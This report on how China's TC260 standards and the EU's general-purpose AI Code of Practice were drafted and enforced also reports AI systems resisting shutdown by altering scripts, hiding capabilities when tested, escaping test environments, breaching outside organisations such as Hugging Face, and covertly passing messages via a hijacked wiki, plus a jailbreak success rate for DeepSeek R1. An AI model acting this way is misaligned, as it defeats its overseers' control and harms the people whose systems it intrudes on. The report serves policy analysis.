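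The 1,000-company target measures participation rather than compliance. It also covers the whole AI industry, from chips to smart cities, and safety and governance are only one of the plan's seven parts. Most of these companies would promote standards written by others rather than help write them. That is closer to the Vietnamese trial's information-only treatment, which did not raise compliance. A Chinese company may respond differently when its ability to launch a product depends on the standard.

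### Filings, campaigns and labels

The first eleven companies filed in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the CAC counted 302 filed services. This is strong evidence that companies follow the procedure, but they would have to follow it even if they thought the tests were pointless.

The CAC also acts against services already in use. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Such campaigns make the threat of enforcement credible, but they also make it harder to tell whether companies follow the standards because they accept them or because they fear punishment.

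The labelling of AI-generated content shows how voluntary guidance can become mandatory. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes TC260's labelling guide as a supporting document for the 2023 rules. Since September 2025, new rules from the CAC and three other agencies have required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. A national standard sets out the labelling method, and its number has no "T" because it is mandatory.

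Labelling would be a good subject for a study comparing companies that helped draft the standards with companies that did not. Anyone can generate an image with each company's app and look for the label, whereas checking training data requires access to the company's files. A researcher could also test whether labels appear in less visible products, where a company has less reason to worry about inspectors.

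### What the standard tests

The standard divides the risks of training data and AI output into 31 types. Each needs a minimum number of questions in the bank used to test a model's answers:

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
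| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on the first two groups. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870. A question about making a nerve agent could count under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require one. None of the 31 types covers a model that deceives its developers or resists being shut down.

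The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help create malware or biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard leaves them out. The omission could look like a concession to industry, since more companies helped draft the 2025 version. TC260 may also have dropped the warning because it was too general for a standard built around checks that an assessor can carry out.

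Officials may simply have thought these dangers less urgent. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It also reports that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks. If the state did not ask for tests of loss of control, companies had no need to lobby against them.

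### The Governance Framework

TC260 covers these dangers more fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which provides guidance rather than tests for filing. The first version, in September 2024, already gave frontier risks "substantial treatment", according to *AI Safety in China*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main changes in the second version, a year later, as a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them.

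TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about loss of control. Citing industry reports, it describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or hid their capabilities when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI which improves itself might develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework's principles include keeping AI under human control at all times, although the same chapter makes promoting innovation the top priority.

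The Framework also criticises developers, saying that companies with closed models design their safeguards alone, using rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Companies helped prepare the document, so its criticism of their own practice suggests that they did not control the text.

The official account of who took part mostly credits the state. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organised the work under the CAC's guidance. It names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and describes the others only as professional bodies, research institutes and companies. After the framework's second version, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence through TC260's technical expertise.

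A danger described in the Framework becomes part of a company's testing only after several more steps. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan of the standards it would write to implement the first Framework. The committee then has to draft each standard, and officials have to use it in filing or enforcement. By April 2026 TC260 had not updated the plan to match the second Framework, though AI Safety in China expected this to be an early task for WG9.

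TC260's published priorities for 2026 include "guardrails" and the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The priorities do not list loss of control by name. Work on agents could still cover part of it, because an agent that takes permissions nobody gave it is both an ordinary security problem and an early form of the danger the Framework describes.

### How Chinese models perform in outside tests

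AI Safety in China reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, tested agents on phones and other devices in early 2026. It found low rates of harmful content, but many of the agents struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This could be because companies worked hardest on the risks that the filing tests cover, or because harmful text is easier to filter than harmful actions.

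In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority separately tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

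In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had released the model a month after the state issued the standard the company helped draft, but before the standard took effect. A model can pass a test of plain questions and still fail when users try to trick it. The testers work for a government that competes with China in AI, but small choices in method cannot explain so large a gap.

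Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests leading Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The May result is consistent with the idea that developers neglect risks they are not required to test for. But the platform includes foreign models that never went through Chinese filing, so China's standards cannot be the whole explanation.

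Publishing a safety framework, a plan for handling severe risks, is another sign that a company goes beyond the filing tests. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers and listed such a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but not for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. All three Chinese companies had been drafting units for at least one version of the generative AI requirements, but that standard is about content, and working on it had evidently not led them to publish a framework.

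### Drafters and non-drafters

None of these tests compares Chinese companies that drafted the requirements with similar companies that did not. The three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed were all drafters. CAICT has historically published its results without naming the companies, so outsiders cannot match scores to the list of drafting units.

The two lists of drafters would allow a better comparison. Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, appear on neither. DeepSeek joined for the second version and Zhipu left after the first, so a researcher could check whether either company's conduct changed relative to its competitors'. This comparison would not detect improvement across the whole industry, but it could show whether drafters take more voluntary measures, such as testing for deception, than other companies do.

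Companies outside the drafting lists have also taken steps on safety. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Zhipu was a drafting unit in 2024, but Moonshot and ByteDance were on neither list. These are only three cases, and all three companies had other reasons to act, including talks between China and the United States on AI and growing official concern about dangerous capabilities.

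## How the EU's general-purpose AI code was written

The European Union (EU) also involved AI companies in writing detailed safety rules for their models, but it gave them a less direct role in drafting than China did. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies commented on drafts and met the experts in separate workshops, and each could then decide whether to sign the code.

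### Article 56 and the effect of signing

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

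The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the usual dilemma in regulating a fast-changing technology: detailed rules may be obsolete before they apply, while vague rules leave companies unsure what compliance requires.

Article 56 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code of practice that fills in the detail. Civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process", which is a weaker role. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives judge whether the code is adequate, and both approved this one.

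Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods. Companies that do not sign must prove their compliance in another adequate way, and Soder and Prović expect them to face closer scrutiny. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

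The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The arrangement is still co-regulation, but a binding law backed it from the start, whereas the disinformation code began as a purely voluntary promise.

### Eleven months of drafting

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on different aspects of safety.

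Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments joined the opening online meeting on 30 September, and the number later passed 1,000. They could comment during working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354 and a survey on the second drew 336.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission invited them because they were the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Providers could therefore influence the drafters before there was a draft to compare with later versions, as Tencent may have done with China's rule on deepfakes.

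The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, with more provider workshops after each. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the final version, which came ten weeks late. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that technology businesses were meanwhile pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. The Commission refused at the time, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August.

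### What changed in the safety chapter

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters expected it to cover between five and 15 companies at any time, so most of the 1,000 participants were discussing rules that would not apply to them.

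In the third draft, this part of the code had 16 commitments. The final chapter has ten, but the authors merged several, so the count alone does not show that the rules became weaker. Four provisions give a better idea of what happened:

| Provision | In the AI Act | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Providers must evaluate models, but the Act does not say who does the testing | Required before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
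| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report without undue delay, with details in separate measures | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks to assess | Systemic risks, with no fixed list | Four named risks and a longer optional list | The same four, plus any others the company identifies |
| Whistleblowers | Existing EU directive applies | Separate promise not to retaliate | Reference to the existing directive |

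The code most clearly goes beyond the Act in requiring outside evaluation. A company could have complied with the Act by having its own staff test a model, so providers could object to the added requirement. The code kept it but allows a company that searches in time and finds no suitable evaluator to proceed, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal because few outside groups can test the largest models, and the company sets the terms on which they would work.

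Companies had less room to argue about incident reporting, because the Act itself requires it. Under the final chapter, a company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The list of risks changed more. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. Civil society groups objected, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the code was narrowing the law. Under the final text, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must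 also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides which of these its model poses.

This is almost the reverse of the Chinese standard, which tests for discrimination but not for loss of control. The European choice can be explained without lobbying, since several of the people who wrote the code work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, and the Act covers discrimination separately, in its rules for systems used in areas such as hiring.

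The clearest loss was the whistleblower provision. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the AI Office, and to remind staff every year of the AI Office's mailbox for such reports, if one existed. Soder and Prović report that the final text only refers to the EU's whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the largest developers have their research staff. The loss matters because, as the Boeing case showed, a company's own staff may be the only people who know of a dangerous test result. The drafters may have cut the promise because a law on the subject already existed, or because companies disliked it.

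The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators, measurable targets that earlier drafts had attached to the commitments, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The advisory panel on the first disinformation code had complained about the same lack of measurable targets. Reports to a regulator with legal powers are a better substitute for such targets than the platforms' voluntary reports were, but companies still choose much of what they measure.

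### The dispute over access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published a report on how the code was drafted. They argued that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups said had privileged access.

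Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites as evidence a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025 in which, it reports, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU.

Similar complaints followed as the code neared completion. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies. That month the two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting and said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

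The Commission never hid the workshops, and Article 56 itself treats providers differently from everyone else. There is also a practical case for meeting them separately. Only a developer knows, for example, how long it takes to test its model before release, or which security measures would stop its researchers from working. Companies are unlikely to discuss such details in a meeting with hundreds of other people, some from competitors. The people who heard these arguments and decided what to write had no financial interest in the outcome.

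Neither side has shown how much the companies changed the code. The workshops gave providers an opportunity others lacked, but this does not prove that they got what they asked for. Independent authors can also be persuaded, and they depended on the companies for facts they could not check. The chairs wrote in the third draft that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but they did not trace each change to the participant who wanted it. A researcher would need records of the workshop discussions as well as the drafts to distinguish useful corrections from concessions.

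Pressure came from the US government as well as from companies. Kroet reports that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Two members of the European Parliament who lead its work on implementing the Act later acknowledged the lobbying and the geopolitical pressure. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they still thought the final text balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands. They urged all providers to sign and warned against purely symbolic adherence.

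### Company seats on the standards committee

The EU follows a different procedure for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in education or the courts. Its detailed rules are harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A seat on this committee may be worth more than a place in the code's workshops, because company staff can help write the text and the text has a stronger legal effect.

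The number of seats companies hold is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory of 143 committee members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Companies held 38% of the seats, or 55% if consultancies are included, compared with 9% for civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

In written answers that January, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. In its later reply to the Ombudswoman, it took a different position, citing a survey begun in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the committee's working groups.

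The difference may come from a change in membership or from how the experts were counted. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, well above the campaigners' 143. A self-employed consultant might be counted as "independent" in the survey but as a corporate representative by the campaigners. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also restricts experts from revealing who said something that is not in the official minutes.

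The number of seats is a rough measure of influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. A consumer organisation has experts in every working group, while an environmental one mostly monitors the work. The EU helps fund such groups, giving the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards. These groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process, which large companies can bear more easily.

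The Commission also has some control over the result. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they explain the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission rejected an existing international AI management standard as a way to meet one of the Act's duties, because the standard's idea of risk was too different from the Act's. That decision went against any company experts who hoped to reuse standards they already followed.

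Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) nevertheless warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Their paper is a legal analysis and does not measure what companies changed.

So far the standards have affected compliance mainly by being late. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" that October to speed up the work. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the standards were not ready. This gave companies more time to comply, whether or not their own experts had slowed the drafting. By comparison, the 13 people who wrote the code finished in under a year.

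### What the Ombudswoman found

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the standards to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September.

Much of the dispute concerned when a standard becomes law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this covers only standards it has cited in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anjinho was not satisfied at first, and in April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that the court had not decided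 whether the public interest extended to minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), asked for a meeting about the Commission's power to require more openness.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how.

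The decision clears the Commission of breaching its administrative duties, but it does not establish that companies lacked influence over the standards, which was not the legal question. Without a public list of affiliations, researchers cannot compare companies that helped draft a European standard with those that did not. China's standards are more transparent in this respect because they name the drafting organisations.

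### Who signed and who refused

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that, the day after the code was published, Meta and Google wanted to study the text before deciding whether to sign, and OpenAI was still examining it. OpenAI soon agreed to sign. Google followed at the end of July but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

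The Commission's list has 21 full signatories and one partial one:

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

Many of the other 14 are small or specialised companies, such as the French developer Pleias. Few of them are likely to train a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply, so it probably places little burden on them. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what companies think of the chapter's requirements.

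Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis, since the Act does not require outside evaluation. Meta refused even though it had lobbied on the drafts and campaigners counted it among the companies with privileged access.

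Elon Musk's company xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter was an overreach. One of that chapter's five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), is to identify and respect copyright holders' reservations when collecting text from the web. xAI must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

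It is harder to tell why the three Chinese companies did not adopt the code. They may consider the European market too small to justify the paperwork, or object to opening their records to a foreign regulator. Their work on China's own standard evidently did not lead them to adopt the European code, but there was little reason to expect that it would, because the two texts cover such different risks.

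### What a refusal reveals

China requires developers to file, so a filing does not show what a company thinks of the tests. Responses to the European code show some differences between companies. Meta's refusal is public evidence of an objection that a Chinese developer would have had to keep to itself or raise in private. xAI's decision is more informative because it accepted the safety measures but rejected the others.

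A signature is weaker evidence of a company's attitude to safety than a refusal. Companies that sign avoid having to prove compliance some other way, and may hope for better relations with a regulator that can fine them, so they may have signed because it was the easiest option. A refusal doesn't prove carelessness either, since Meta, which refused, remains bound by the Act and could in principle test its models as thoroughly as a signatory.

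Because companies could refuse to sign, they also had power over the text. A code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the companies knew it. Kaplan had said in February 2025, with two more versions to come, that Meta would not sign the code as it then stood. The drafters had a reason to soften provisions that might drive companies away. Chinese officials writing the filing rules had less need to worry about this, because developers could not opt out.

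## What the EU code's signatories did after signing

Companies that signed the EU's general-purpose AI code in 2025 had a year before the AI Office could enforce the AI Act against them. Their conduct in that year is useful evidence because they could ignore the code with little immediate risk of a penalty. Two signatories faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when their AI agents escaped control and they had to decide what to tell the regulator.

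### Three documents for the AI Office

Under the safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies whose models pose systemic risk must give the AI Office three kinds of document:

| Document | Main content | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company assesses severe risks, how much risk it accepts and what it does beyond that level | Within five business days of the company approving it |
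| Model report | How the company tested a particular model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable | By the model's release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Serious-incident report | What happened and how the company is responding | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The AI Office sees the full framework and model reports, while the public gets at most a summary. Outside researchers can therefore study what companies say they will do, but they see much less of the evidence that a particular model was safe enough to release.

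### What the published frameworks contain

Many developers had described their safety practices before the code was final. A review from the University of Oxford, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta, for passages relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the code. It did not judge whether the companies complied, but it provides a baseline, since signing the code cannot have caused a company to adopt a practice it already had.

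OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code and new laws. The document builds on the company's older Preparedness Framework, so the code may have changed how OpenAI presents its safety work more than how it does the work.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed a good part of the gap without new research. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

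These scores measure the quality of written promises. A company may test its models carefully but describe the tests badly, or publish an excellent framework and ignore it. The study also appeared in December 2025, only months after companies signed, and its criteria differ from the code's requirements, so it is better evidence of where companies started than of what signing achieved.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it was one of the 12 and had its own framework before the code was final. Having a framework therefore does not distinguish signatories from non-signatories.

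### Cooperation before fines were possible

In the first half of 2026, two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, responded differently when the Commission wanted access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access if needed once its powers began in August.

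Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web. The company agreed before the AI Office could compel it to, but it knew that the office would soon have that power. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that signing the code doesn't reliably predict how readily a company will give the regulator access to a model.

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. By August 2026, many had published only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv did not separate signatories from other developers, so this finding does not show whether signing made a difference.

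### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies continued to take part after the code was finished. A Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, began work at the start of 2026. It is meant to help companies apply the code consistently, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a compliance newsletter.

The code leaves many questions for such a group to discuss, such as which models count as "comparable" when a company wants to skip outside evaluation. Regular meetings let companies learn what the AI Office expects and let officials learn where the text does not fit practice.

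The taskforce could also weaken the code without changing its text. If companies persuaded officials to define "comparable" loosely, fewer models would need outside evaluation. Unlike the managers in Edelman's study, the signatories have a formal role in interpreting the rule. Civil society groups could comment on every draft of the code, but they have no equal place in a taskforce of signatories.

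The taskforce's stated purpose is to interpret the code, so it does little to reveal whether a member keeps its promises. The nuclear operators' institute also brought competitors together, but it had them inspect one another. Records of the taskforce's discussions would show whether companies used the discussions to clarify their duties or to narrow them. Some developers want an even larger role. After the summer's incidents, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

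### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion first, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI said the following week, on 21 July, that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the news became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

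The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand information, evaluate models and ask companies to reduce risks. The Commission can impose fines, including on a company that refuses to answer a request or gives a misleading answer but has broken no other rule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel through which people working with AI companies can report violations. Staff can use it to report a worrying test result, but it does not replace the promise not to retaliate that the drafters cut from the code.

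On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach until then as "very cooperative". Mätzler runs a firm that represents AI developers in the EU, so this is a view from the industry's side.

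Many of these requests concerned copyright, but officials also asked the most advanced developers about safety, including how they secured their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Cooperation could thus spare a company a formal request, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

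OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named the two companies as recipients and had said that several Chinese firms had also received requests. Refusing to sign the code therefore did not exempt a company from the AI Office's requests.

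In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

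A company facing proceedings can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents these procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. The rules also cover how companies must give officials access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help evaluate it.

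### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but reached real systems.

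The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports the companies' side. 张颖 (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Enter the Law's View"), points out that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents may not have begun for these models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

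The Commission has given more than one answer. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, which could bring much of the work inside an AI company under the Act. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under this narrower reading, a company could test a dangerous model carelessly and face no consequences under the Act as long as the model did not escape.

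According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument addresses what went wrong more directly, but it holds only if the Act covers internal research.

The Commission may have an easier case against OpenAI, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore already had duties to secure the model and report serious incidents. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The Commission might have to show that GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident was enough to put OpenAI in breach of those duties.

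Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation rather than decide case by case. He says the Act would need an update if the exemption is as broad as the companies' defenders think.

The exemption comes from the Act itself, so companies did not win it in the code's drafting workshops. The code goes further than the Act. In its opening principles, signatories recognise the need to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. If Scannell is right, signatories have promised to take care during a stage when the Act provides no penalty for failing to do so. Their conduct at that stage is therefore a direct test of internalization.

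### Safe practice and reporting

Signing the code did not ensure safe practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain models they were testing, a year after accepting the safety chapter. 张颖 reports that security experts who investigated found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. Signatories had some warning, because the code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

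The code may still have had an effect, because there might have been more incidents without it. The comparison with Meta is weak evidence either way. Borak reports that a Meta model was also involved in a hacking incident that summer. Three companies are too few to compare incident rates, and a company that looks harder for incidents, or admits more of them, will seem less safe.

The companies' disclosures are more encouraging. Both told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew that their models were responsible, and before the AI Office could fine them, though its power to do so was about to begin. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent was behind the intrusion, so OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would trace it to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI, when officials and journalists were already watching for similar cases. The reporting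 rules seem to have influenced both companies, but neither disclosure shows what a company would do if it expected nobody to find out.

A second case involving OpenAI comes closer to that test. Researchers outside the company found that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew weeks before saying anything. OpenAI has filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission will not say when it received the report.

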